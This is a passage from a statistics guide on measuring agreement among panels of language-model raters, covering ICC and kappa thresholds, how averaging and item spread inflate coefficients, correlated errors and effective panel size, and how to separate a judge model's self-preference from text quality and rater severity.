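The usual bands for the ICC come from a guideline by Koo and Li. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarises them as poor reliability below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9 and excellent above 0.9. For kappa, most researchers use the bands Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which agreement is fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80 and almost perfect above 0.80.

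Applied to the 12 scores in the example, these conventions give almost every possible verdict:

| Coefficient | Value | Conventional verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(3,k) | 0.96 | excellent |
| ICC(3,1) | 0.89 | good |
| ICC(2,k) | 0.85 | good |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.66 | moderate |
| Weighted kappa, average of pairs | 0.63 | substantial |
| Interval alpha | 0.58 | too low even for tentative conclusions |

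None of these bands was based on the consequences of a wrong conclusion in a particular study. Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints them beside Altman's version, which replaces "substantial" with "good" and "almost perfect" with "very good". The paper also notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

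The bands also change as researchers pass them on. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a study in which listeners judged recordings of acted emotions, credits Koo and Li with a different set, in which 0.75 and above is excellent. It describes its own single-rater ICC of 0.751 as good, although that value is excellent under the bands it cites.

Even a suitable threshold is of limited use without a confidence interval. For the example panel, the standard 95% interval for ICC(3,1) runs from 0.47 to 0.99, or from poor to excellent, because the panel rated only four descriptions. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend choosing the lowest acceptable alpha first and then estimating the chance that the true value falls below it. In their example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles from 0 to 3, though not everyone rated every article. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, and recalculating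 it on 10,000 random resamples of the paired ratings gave a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81. The true alpha had about a 1% chance of being below 0.70 and about a 95% chance of being below 0.80, so the same ratings would be acceptable for a purpose that requires 0.70 but clearly inadequate for one that requires 0.80.

Hayes and Krippendorff also dismiss the common test of whether agreement is better than chance. Data can easily pass it and still be too unreliable to use.

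### Similar items lower a coefficient

All the chance-corrected coefficients and ICCs compare disagreement between raters with differences between items, so they fall when the items are more alike, even if the raters disagree no more than before. If the panel means of D1 to D4 were half as far apart, while the models' severities and the residuals stayed the same, the mean square for items would drop to a quarter. ICC(3,1) would fall from 0.89 to 0.63, and ICC(2,1) from 0.66 to 0.30.

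A large benchmark shows the same effect. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had language models translate English sentences into another language and back. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then scored how much of the meaning had survived, from 1 to 5. Most translations score near the top of the scale, so the validation study used a sample of 300 with equal numbers from four score bands. On this balanced sample, the three models had an ordinal alpha of 0.82, and 92% of their paired scores were within one point. On the full benchmark, within-one agreement was higher (95%) but alpha was lower (0.77). With a threshold of 0.80, the panel would pass on the balanced sample and fail on the full benchmark, even though its scores were closer together there.

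Mixing different kinds of item has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues found a reliability of 0.944 for their models' average on the 0–5 scale when they pooled items from six benchmarks. Within single benchmarks, it was 0.969 for sentence similarity and 0.963 for toxicity, but only 0.632 for chatbot answers and 0.573 for news summaries. They call the pooled figure a "reliability illusion" because the easier tasks dominate it. A panel that rates both mild worries and extreme terrors could look equally reliable while hardly distinguishing one mild worry from another.

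### Averaging raises a coefficient

The reliability of an average grows with the number of raters. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* comparable raters has

*R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

provided that their errors are unrelated. With an *r* of 0.66 and three models, *R* is 0.85, which is how ICC(2,1) becomes ICC(2,k) in the example. Sixteen raters with an *r* of only 0.20 would reach 0.80.

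In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 players of a game rated six items for accuracy. Their ICC(2,1) was 0.31, so one player's score was a poor guide to another's. Their ICC(3,k) was higher, at 0.99, almost entirely because it describes the average of all the players' scores. The reliability of that average would still be 0.99 if differences in the players' severity were counted as error.

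Panels of different sizes therefore need a common basis for comparison. On news summaries, Li and colleagues report a reliability of 0.930 for the average of 12 students and 0.573 for the average of six models. Applying the formula in reverse gives about 0.53 for one student and 0.18 for one model. On chatbot answers, the single-rater figures are 0.43 and 0.22. The students still agreed with each other much more than the models did, but a single student was only moderately reliable. The estimates for each benchmark are based on only 25 items.

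### Agreement on systems can hide disagreement on items

Many panels rate texts to compare the systems that wrote them. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 language models 74 questions from examinations for Brazilian judges. Four models rated every answer from 0 to 10 against the official marking guides. Kendall's W was 0.984. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was at least 0.897 for every two raters. The 23 systems form 253 pairs, so even the two raters that agreed least ordered only about 13 pairs differently.

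Pires and colleagues calculated these figures from each model rater's ranking of the 23 systems, which was based on an average over all 74 questions. Disagreements about single answers largely cancel out in such averages. Suppose two model raters' scores for single answers correlated at only 0.20, entirely because some systems were better than others. By the formula for averages, which also applies to questions, their average scores for the systems would correlate at about 0.95. The raters could therefore disagree a lot about any one answer and still produce a W of 0.984.

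The systems in this study were also easy to tell apart, with average scores from 1.82 to 6.97. W is unaffected by differences in how severely the models score. For example, GPT-5.1 gave the best system an average of 6.45, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7.43.

A study of feelings could make the same mistake by having a panel rate descriptions written by 20 language models and reporting near-perfect agreement on which model's descriptions are most intense. That result would support a ranking of the 20 writers, but it would not show that the panel agreed about D2.

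### A coefficient can describe the items instead of the rater

Some reliability coefficients need only one rater, which makes them tempting when a second model is expensive. The main examples are internal-consistency coefficients, which measure how consistently the parts of a test rank the things it measures. Cronbach's alpha belongs to this group when researchers calculate it across questions instead of raters, and KR-20 is its version for yes-or-no answers.

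In September 2026, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* tested whether KR-20 reflects anything about the model doing the rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists. The answers were built from known parts, so the correct verdict on every point was certain. On the 180 answers with usable output, the model got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, yet its KR-20 was 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for error-free verdicts.

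The near-equality was partly luck. When the study scattered errors at random among the correct verdicts, at the same rates as the model's, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. The model's actual errors clustered within answers and questions, which made its verdicts look more consistent and raised KR-20 again. Changing the answers had a much larger effect. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when they varied widely.

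Comparing a coefficient with its value for an error-free rater is a good check, but it requires correct answers, which don't exist for ratings of numbness or panic. Researchers can still follow the study's other recommendation and report the spread of the items beside any reliability coefficient. The study criticises Choi and colleagues on this point because they judged a model unfit to rate when its reliability fell below their 0.7 minimum, although the same model could pass on more varied texts.

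### Comparing published panels

In M-GATE, three models agreed with each other more than three professional linguists did when scoring the same 300 translations under the same instructions. Alpha was 0.82 for the models and 0.69 for the linguists. Exact agreement was 59% for the models and 51% for the linguists, and agreement within one point was 92% and 79%.

Burkert and colleagues may have widened that gap by balancing the sample on the models' scores. A translation can only have a panel average near 1 or 5 if all three models scored it similarly, but the linguists could still disagree about it. Closer agreement does not make the models more accurate, because models can agree by making the same errors. One model's scores correlated with one linguist's at about 0.65, compared with about 0.83 between two models. The two groups' averages correlated at 0.78, and the models' average was 0.21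 points lower.

The M-GATE scale was also unusually specific. For most sentences, the models and linguists were told what meaning the translation had to preserve, and for the hardest ones they also saw examples of translations that deserved a 5, a 3 and a 1. A panel given only "emotional intensity" and two anchors has much less guidance. Its reliability may be closer to the low single-model reliabilities that Li and colleagues' study found for chatbot answers and news summaries.

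In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied yes-or-no judgments about mental health. They wrote 16 messages in the voice of people experiencing psychosis and collected a reply to every message from each of four chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen and Kimi K2 then judged the 64 replies on seven criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Two people judged the same replies, agreed with a kappa of 0.80, and settled their differences to form a consensus.

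Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Between pairs of models, it ranged from 0.51 for Gemini and Kimi to 0.70 for Gemini and Qwen. The majority vote of the three reached 0.74, slightly below Gemini alone, so adding the two weaker raters did not improve agreement with the human consensus here.

Agreement also varied widely between criteria, which the overall figures don't show. The majority vote agreed with people almost perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, with a kappa of 0.97. Kappa was only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the delusion, which is fair agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to define in observable terms. Emotional intensity is probably more like embellishment than like the presence of a referral.

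The alpha of 0.82 for translations and the kappas of 0.51 to 0.75 for psychosis do not show that models agree better about translations. Ordinal alpha treats two neighbouring scores on a five-point scale as a small disagreement, but yes-or-no ratings don't allow partial disagreement. The two sets of items also differ in how varied they are. A fair comparison would need the same items, scale and coefficient.

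### Matching the coefficient to the claim

The choice of coefficient should follow from what the researcher wants to say about the ratings. For the example panel, the options are:

| Claim | Suitable measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The average of these three models separates the descriptions consistently | ICC(3,k) | 0.96 |
| Three other, comparable models would give similar average scores | ICC(2,k) | 0.85 |
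| Any one model's score could replace another's | ICC(2,1) or interval alpha | 0.66 or 0.58 |
| The models put the descriptions in the same order | Kendall's W | 0.94 |
| Two models rarely differ by more than a point | within-one agreement | 75% |
| The models agree on which descriptions score 5 or more | kappa on that yes-or-no result, average of pairs | 0.67 |

The last claim needs its own calculation because agreement on scores can differ from agreement on which scores reach a cut-off. Models A and B agree completely on which descriptions score 5 or more, and model C differs from both on D2. The dependability index, a psychometric statistic that also takes a cut-off and runs from 0 to 1, can't replace this calculation because it is a ratio of squared distances from the cut-off, not the probability of a correct decision. In the checklist study, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 for verdicts that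 contained no errors.

W or tau on the systems' average scores is appropriate for comparing systems, with an item-level coefficient beside it if the study also discusses single texts. For any ICC, Koo and Li recommend stating the statistical model, whether the value is for one rater or an average, whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and the confidence interval. A panel study can report all of that in one sentence, along with the standard deviation of the items' average scores.

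## Errors that models share and the effective size of a panel

Averaging cancels errors only where they differ between raters. If the right score for D2 were 5 and three models gave it 4, 5 and 6, the panel mean would be 5. If all three gave it a 4, the mean would be a point too low, and it would still be a point too low with thirty models that made the same error.

Most panels fall between these cases. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would have as much random error as the panel's. Suppose that each of *k* models makes errors with variance σ², and that any two models' errors have a correlation of *r*. The panel mean then has an error variance of

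*σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k*

The average of *n* independent raters has an error variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

*effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

The effective number is *k* when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. As a panel grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred models are equivalent to fewer than two independent raters. Survey researchers have long used the formula for samples whose members resemble one another. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) derives it for averages of numerical scores, so it applies to 1–7 ratings as well as to votes.

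### Nine models worth two votes

In May 2026, Kohli applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models labelled items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item. In two of its datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the rater decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the rater picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal shares of low, medium and high human disagreement, and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

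On MNLI, the errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the effective number

*9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18*

The ceiling at that correlation is about 2.6. Five models already reached 1.96 on average, so the last four added little.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of raters | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
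| Accuracy of the panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent voters | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel's accuracy fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction for independent voters. The panel was about as accurate as its best member on MNLI and less accurate on the other two datasets. Even when all nine models gave the same label, as they did on 319 MNLI items, the label was wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

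The prediction comes from a null model, a simulation of what would happen if the models did not share errors. Kohli counted how often each model gave each label when a particular label was correct, separately for three levels of human disagreement. The simulation drew nine votes per item independently from these frequencies and took the majority. It therefore reproduced the real models' accuracy, their usual confusions between labels and their higher error rate on disputed items, omitting only their tendency to fail together on particular items.

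Human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard, so the simulation may understate how much of the shortfall comes from shared difficulty. On MNLI, difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall with three difficulty levels and 13.5% with ten. The cause matters less to a researcher using the panel, because the errors fail to cancel either way. People share errors too, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters on these datasets.

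Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' answers more random left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. On RewardBench, where models choose the better of two chatbot answers, the effective number was 1.99.

### Why cleverer voting barely helped

Kohli also tried alternatives to the simple majority. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each model's reliability from the votes alone. It assumes that errors are independent, so when models share an error, it can raise its estimate of their reliability and lower its estimate for a model that correctly disagrees. On MNLI it reached 70.7%, below the simple majority. Weighting models by their measured accuracy, which requires human labels, reached 72.2%.

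Dawid–Skene gave the best stable result, raising accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed just under 11% of the 7.6-point gap. Another method, which weighted the models to offset the correlations between their errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but was less accurate than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Weights can only change how much each vote counts. If eight models make the same error and the ninth is right, a voting rule has to follow the ninth on that item but not on items where it is alone and wrong, and it is usually hard to tell these cases apart from the votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87%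 of the time on average.

### Average member or best member

These results seem to contradict the success Verga and colleagues reported for panels. Kohli explains the difference by saying that Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average single rater, not the best one. Their panel also outperformed GPT-4, which was not a member. Kohli's own panel meets the easier standard of beating its average member, scoring 72.0% on MNLI compared with an average of 67.5%.

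A fair argument for panels is that nobody can tell which member is best without human labels. A researcher picking one of the nine blindly might have chosen GPT-4o-mini, which was right on 64.4% of the MNLI items. A panel protects against relying on a weak model, even if it is worth only two independent votes.

Some panels also beat every member. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "colour: silver", using three different prompts each. The 21 combinations had an average error correlation of 0.36 and an effective number of about 2.6, yet none outperformed the majority vote. An expert audited 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none, but the audit covered only verdicts that also matched the label assigned when the description was generated, and zero out of 100 is still compatible with an error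 rate of about 3%. Even so, unanimity was probably more trustworthy here than on MNLI, perhaps because the product description usually contains the answer, whereas a description rated for numbness does not.

### Computing the correlation for 1–7 ratings

Kohli's method needs a correct label for each item, and emotional intensity has none. The usual substitute is the average score from many human readers. Each model's error, called a residual, is then its score minus that average. The researcher correlates the residuals of every pair of models across the items and puts the mean correlation into the formula.

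Suppose that a large group of readers gave the four descriptions average scores of 2, 5, 4 and 6:

| Item | Readers' average | Model A's residual | Model B's residual | Model C's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: unease | 2 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| D2: numbness | 5 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| D3: anger | 4 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| D4: panic | 6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The residuals correlate at 0.90 for models A and B, 0.69 for A and C, and 0.90 for B and C. The mean is 0.83, so the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.83), or about 1.1, independent raters. Four items are far too few for a reliable estimate. In Kohli's data, the effective number stabilized at about 200 to 300 items.

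A researcher must correlate the residuals rather than the scores. Scores from three perfect raters would correlate at 1 because the descriptions differ, and the formula would wrongly give an effective panel size of one. Correlating residuals still does not reveal constant errors, so a study should also report the panel's average residual. Here the panel scores half a point higher than the readers on average.

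Errors in the human average have the opposite effect and make a panel look worse than it is, because they enter every model's residual. Suppose the models' errors were independent with a variance of 1, and the human averages had an error variance of 0.25, which is roughly what ten readers would give if their scores for a description had a standard deviation of 1.6. The residuals would then correlate at 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, and the panel's effective size would appear to be capped at five.

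Li, Yu and Li (2026) showed this in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, using 32 models and the three ChaosNLI datasets. They measured effective size from how varied the models' errors are. When they based the human reference on 5 labels per item instead of 100, the median effective size fell from 4.24 to 3.35 on MNLI and from 6.50 to 4.32 on AlphaNLI, although the models' answers were the same.

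A panel's effective size also depends on the target it is judged against. The 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes when the target was the most common human label. When Li, Yu and Li instead compared the panel's mix of labels with the mix that people gave, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people drawn at random. They estimate that adding more similar models would raise this to at most 4.0. A researcher could make the same comparison on a seven-point rating scale, but the calculation, like plain kappa, ignores how far apart two scores are.

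There is less direct evidence from rating scales, but it supports the same conclusion. Acharya and colleagues had 13 models rate chatbot answers for qualities such as helpfulness, on scales of 0–4 and 1–5. They recorded whether each model's scores for an answer fell within a set distance of the reference scores. These outcomes correlated at 0.45 to 0.53 between models, which makes three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In one of the two datasets, however, the reference scores came from GPT-4 rather than people.

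*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used residuals to study a more subjective task, rating how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The residuals of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65, which implies a ceiling of 1.5 on a panel's effective size. The researchers' own ratings served as the reference, so any errors in those ratings inflated the correlation.

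### Shared errors across developers and designs

Kim and colleagues also studied multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

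Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities models assign to each answer. Part of the trend may arise simply because strong models fail mainly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially plausible. The trend still suggests that a panel of the strongest models gains less from its size than a panel of weaker ones.

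Models with different designs can also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. They took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers, most of them rated on ordered scales. Three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, judging the same material, repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. For a second classifier-like model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

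Some of these errors may be legitimate differences of opinion. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on material rated by several people, 62 were on texts where those people disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the models' instructions left out. But the models agreed more with each other than with the human labels on all seven sets, and taking the median of the models' ratings never clearly improved on the most accurate single model.

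### Choosing members for diversity

Choosing one model from each developer, as researchers often do to get different errors, helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was only 0.047 higher between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603, came from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Scarinci and colleagues found a modest benefit. Three families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

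Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may achieve so little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

If two models each get 20% of false claims wrong, lowering the correlation between their errors (*r*) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while *r* stays at 0.36 reduces that share to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, shared errors did not fall.

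Choosing panel members by their measured error correlations works better than choosing them by developer. Li, Yu and Li examined every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 models. They could always improve a panel of the most accurate individual models by replacing one or two members. The swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the diversity-based effective size by 25% to 56%. The models removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items.

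Adding a model whose errors differ from the other members' does not always improve a panel. A model that scored descriptions at random would have errors largely unrelated to the others' and could raise the panel's effective size while making its mean score less accurate. A researcher should therefore check how a new member changes the panel's error against human scores.

### What high agreement can show

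High agreement shows that noise and differences between the models are small, and suggests that replacing one model with a similar one would change the results little. It cannot rule out shared errors. The example panel has an ICC(3,k) of 0.96, but when errors are measured against the readers' averages, its three models are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent raters.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that can reveal some shared errors without human labels. The researcher gives each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "D2 is more intense than D3" and "D2 is less intense than D3". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, the check caught 30% to 78% of shared errors, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. It misses consistent errors, so models that always treat numbness as a weak emotion would pass.

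Finding those errors requires human ratings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends collecting them for a random sample of items and correcting the models' results however high the agreement is. The correction, called prediction-powered inference, uses the sample to estimate the models' average error and adjusts the overall result by that amount. This can correct the average while leaving individual scores wrong. Subtracting the example panel's half-point excess would make its overall mean match the readers', but would also move D2 from 4.33 to 3.83, further from the readers' 5.

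## Separating self-preference from quality and severity

The errors described so far do not depend on who wrote the text. Self-preference can arise when models rate their own writing alongside that of other models, for example in a study that asks several models to describe grief and then has each of them score all the descriptions. It is the extra score a model gives its own text, beyond what the text's quality and the model's severity explain. A model that scores its own text highest may not be showing self-preference, because its text may be better than the others.

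Suppose models X, Y and Z each write a set of descriptions and rate all three sets for vividness from 1 to 7. Their average scores are:

| Rater | X's texts | Y's texts | Z's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Y | 5.5 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Z | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

In these made-up scores, the true quality of the three sets is 5, 4 and 3. Rater Y scores everything 0.5 too high, rater Z scores everything 0.5 too low, and each model adds a bonus of 0.3 to its own texts. Rater Y therefore gives its own texts 4 + 0.5 + 0.3, or 4.8. A good measure of self-preference should return 0.3 for all three models.

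One simple measure of self-preference is a rater's score for its own texts minus its average score for the others' texts. Another is the rater's score for its own texts minus the average score that the other raters gave those same texts.

| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own texts minus others' texts, same rater | +1.8 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| Own rater minus other raters, same texts | +0.3 | +1.05 | −0.45 |
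| Rater and text effects both removed | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Comparing one rater's scores across texts removes the effect of the rater's severity, but differences in text quality still affect the result. X appears strongly biased toward its own texts because it writes well, and Z appears biased against its own because it writes badly. Comparing different raters' scores on the same texts removes the effect of quality but not severity, so Y appears the most biased because it is lenient. The first measure is correct only for Y, whose texts happen to be exactly average in quality, and the second only for X, whose severity happens to be exactly average.

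*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier studies of self-preference into these same two kinds. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people who think too well of themselves. Some compared people's self-ratings with their ratings of others, and some compared them with the ratings others gave them. A later approach splits a self-rating into how the person generally rates people, the impression the person makes on everyone, and a remainder specific to the self.

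### Removing both effects

The same split works for a panel:

*score = overall mean + rater's severity + text's quality + bonus (own text only) + noise*

To estimate rater Y's bonus for its own texts, a researcher can predict the score it would give them without one and subtract that from the score it gives. Rater Y scores X's texts 1.0 higher than rater Z does (5.5 against 4.5). Rater Z gives Y's texts 3.5, so without a bonus Y should give them 4.5. It gives them 4.8, so its estimated bonus is 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.3 for X and Z.

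Real scores contain noise, so different ways of calculating the prediction give slightly different answers. A least-squares fit combines them. The researcher estimates severity and quality only from the scores that models give to other models' texts, then compares each model's score for its own texts with the prediction.

A common shortcut subtracts the rater's mean and the text's mean from a score and adds back the overall mean. For rater Y's own texts, this gives 4.8 − 4.6 − 4.1 + 4.1 = 0.2, which is too low because the own-text bonuses also raised the means. If all *k* models have the same bonus, multiplying by *k*/(*k* − 1) corrects this, giving 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.3. If the bonuses differ, no single factor is right, and the fit to other models' texts is safer.

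The method needs at least three models to estimate each model's self-preference bonus. With only X and Y, a researcher can add the scores the two models gave their own texts and subtract the scores they gave each other's, but the result, 5.3 + 4.8 − 4.0 − 5.5 = 0.6, is the sum of the two bonuses. Each bonus could be 0.3, or one could be 0.6 and the other zero.

Studies with many single ratings usually estimate the same quantity with a mixed-effects regression. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used this one for ten models that scored one another's selections of story elements from 1 to 7:

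*score = β₀ + β × is_self + (1 | judge) + (1 | selector) + (1 | selection_id)*

The variable *is_self* is 1 when the rater made the selection and 0 otherwise, so β is the bonus. The terms in brackets are random intercepts, which give each rater, each model that made selections and each selection its own average level. They replace the severity and quality terms in the simple formula and pull levels based on few ratings towards the overall average.

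A single β can average out biases that run in opposite directions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, fitted a similar regression to ratings of medical conversations and found a pooled effect indistinguishable from zero, partly because some models favoured themselves and others did the reverse. A panel study should therefore estimate a separate β for each rater.

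### What the decomposition finds on a real panel

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) applied the decomposition to replies to people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which of the clinicians' criteria each reply met. They scored 25 models, including themselves, from 0 to 1.

Llama 4 Maverick gave high scores to all models' replies, 0.075 above the panel average, which made it seem to favour itself. After the researchers accounted for severity and quality, its score for its own replies was 0.009 lower than predicted. The corresponding differences were +0.012 for Claude and −0.004 for Gemini. Because the fit included the models' scores for themselves, it understated any self-preference by about a third, but correcting for this would raise Claude's figure to only about 0.02. That is well within the panel's ordinary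 disagreement, since scores for other models' replies differed from their predicted values by as much as 0.058.

Differences in severity between raters could have distorted a second check on the same panel. For each model from the same developer as a rater, Rein and colleagues removed that rater and recalculated the score. Every score fell, because a criterion now counted as met only if both remaining raters agreed, rather than two of three. Scores for 14 models unrelated to any rater fell by 0.076 without the lenient Llama, 0.061 without Claude and 0.023 without the stricter Gemini. The top-ranked model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, fell by 0.069 without Meta's Llama, slightly less than the unrelated models did. Comparing it with the average fall of 0.053 across the three removals would have made it look as if Llama had favoured it. The same comparison would have made it look as if Gemini had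 marked Google's models down.

### When the decomposition fails

The formula assumes that a difference in quality moves every rater's score by the same amount, which is false for a rater whose scores are bunched together. Suppose rater Z gave 3.5 to all three sets in the example. Z would have no preference, but the other raters scored Z's texts well below the rest. The fit would therefore predict a score of 2.0 from Z for its own texts and treat the remaining 1.5 as a bonus. Similarly, Chae and colleagues estimated β at 0.181 for all ten models but at 0.003 after excluding two that had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

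The formula also assumes that models show no favouritism when scoring each other's texts, which family preference would violate. Suppose X and Y come from the same developer and add 0.3 to the scores of each other's texts as well as their own. Rater X then gives Y's texts 4.3, and rater Y gives X's texts 5.8. The fitted bonus becomes 0 for X and Y and 0.6 for Z, although all three still add 0.3 to their own texts. Panels with related members therefore need a separate term for family preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also estimates this preference, using controls.

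Finally, the "quality" that the decomposition removes includes any errors that all the raters share. These errors don't matter when testing whether a model treats its own text differently from how the rest of the panel treats it, but measuring favouritism against readers' opinions requires a reference from outside the panel.

### Other models as the reference

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed the DBG score in *Beyond the Surface*. A rater compares its own answers with another model's on many prompts, and the researchers record how often it picks its own. Three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) judge the same pairs, and their combined verdicts serve as the "gold" judgement of how often the rater's answers should have won. The DBG score is the share of comparisons in which the rater picked itself minus the share it won under the gold judgement.

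Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, chose its own answers in 52.3% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but its answers were better in 54.5% according to the gold labels. If anything, Qwen chose its own answers too rarely, even though it chose them more often than Llama did (50.0%).

The derivation assumes that a rater picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where δ is the true difference in quality, *b* is the rater's bias, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ), so

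*DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]*

Subtracting the gold share does not fully remove the effect of quality, because a given bias changes the share most when the answers are evenly matched. A bias of 0.5 raises the share from 50% to 62% when δ is 0, but only from 95% to 97% when δ is 3. The same rater can therefore have a DBG score of 12 points against one opponent and 2 against another.

The method also assumes that the gold models' own biases are small or cancel out. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked this on 100 prompts, where the gold verdict matched a human one 74% of the time. The overall shares for the stronger model were closer, at 66% and 63%. The assumption is harder to defend for a subjective quality, because the gold models may share the errors described in the previous section. If all three gold models underrate numbness, a model that writes about numbness and rates it fairly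 will appear to favour itself.

The main finding was that large models had less self-preference than small ones. The DBG score fell from 21.6% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.4% for the 70-billion version, and from 41.7% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1% for the 14-billion version. But a rater that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time, regardless of the opponent. If its answers deserve to win only 10% of comparisons, its DBG score is 40 points, even though it has no preference. The smallest models may have scored high because they could not tell good answers from bad ones.

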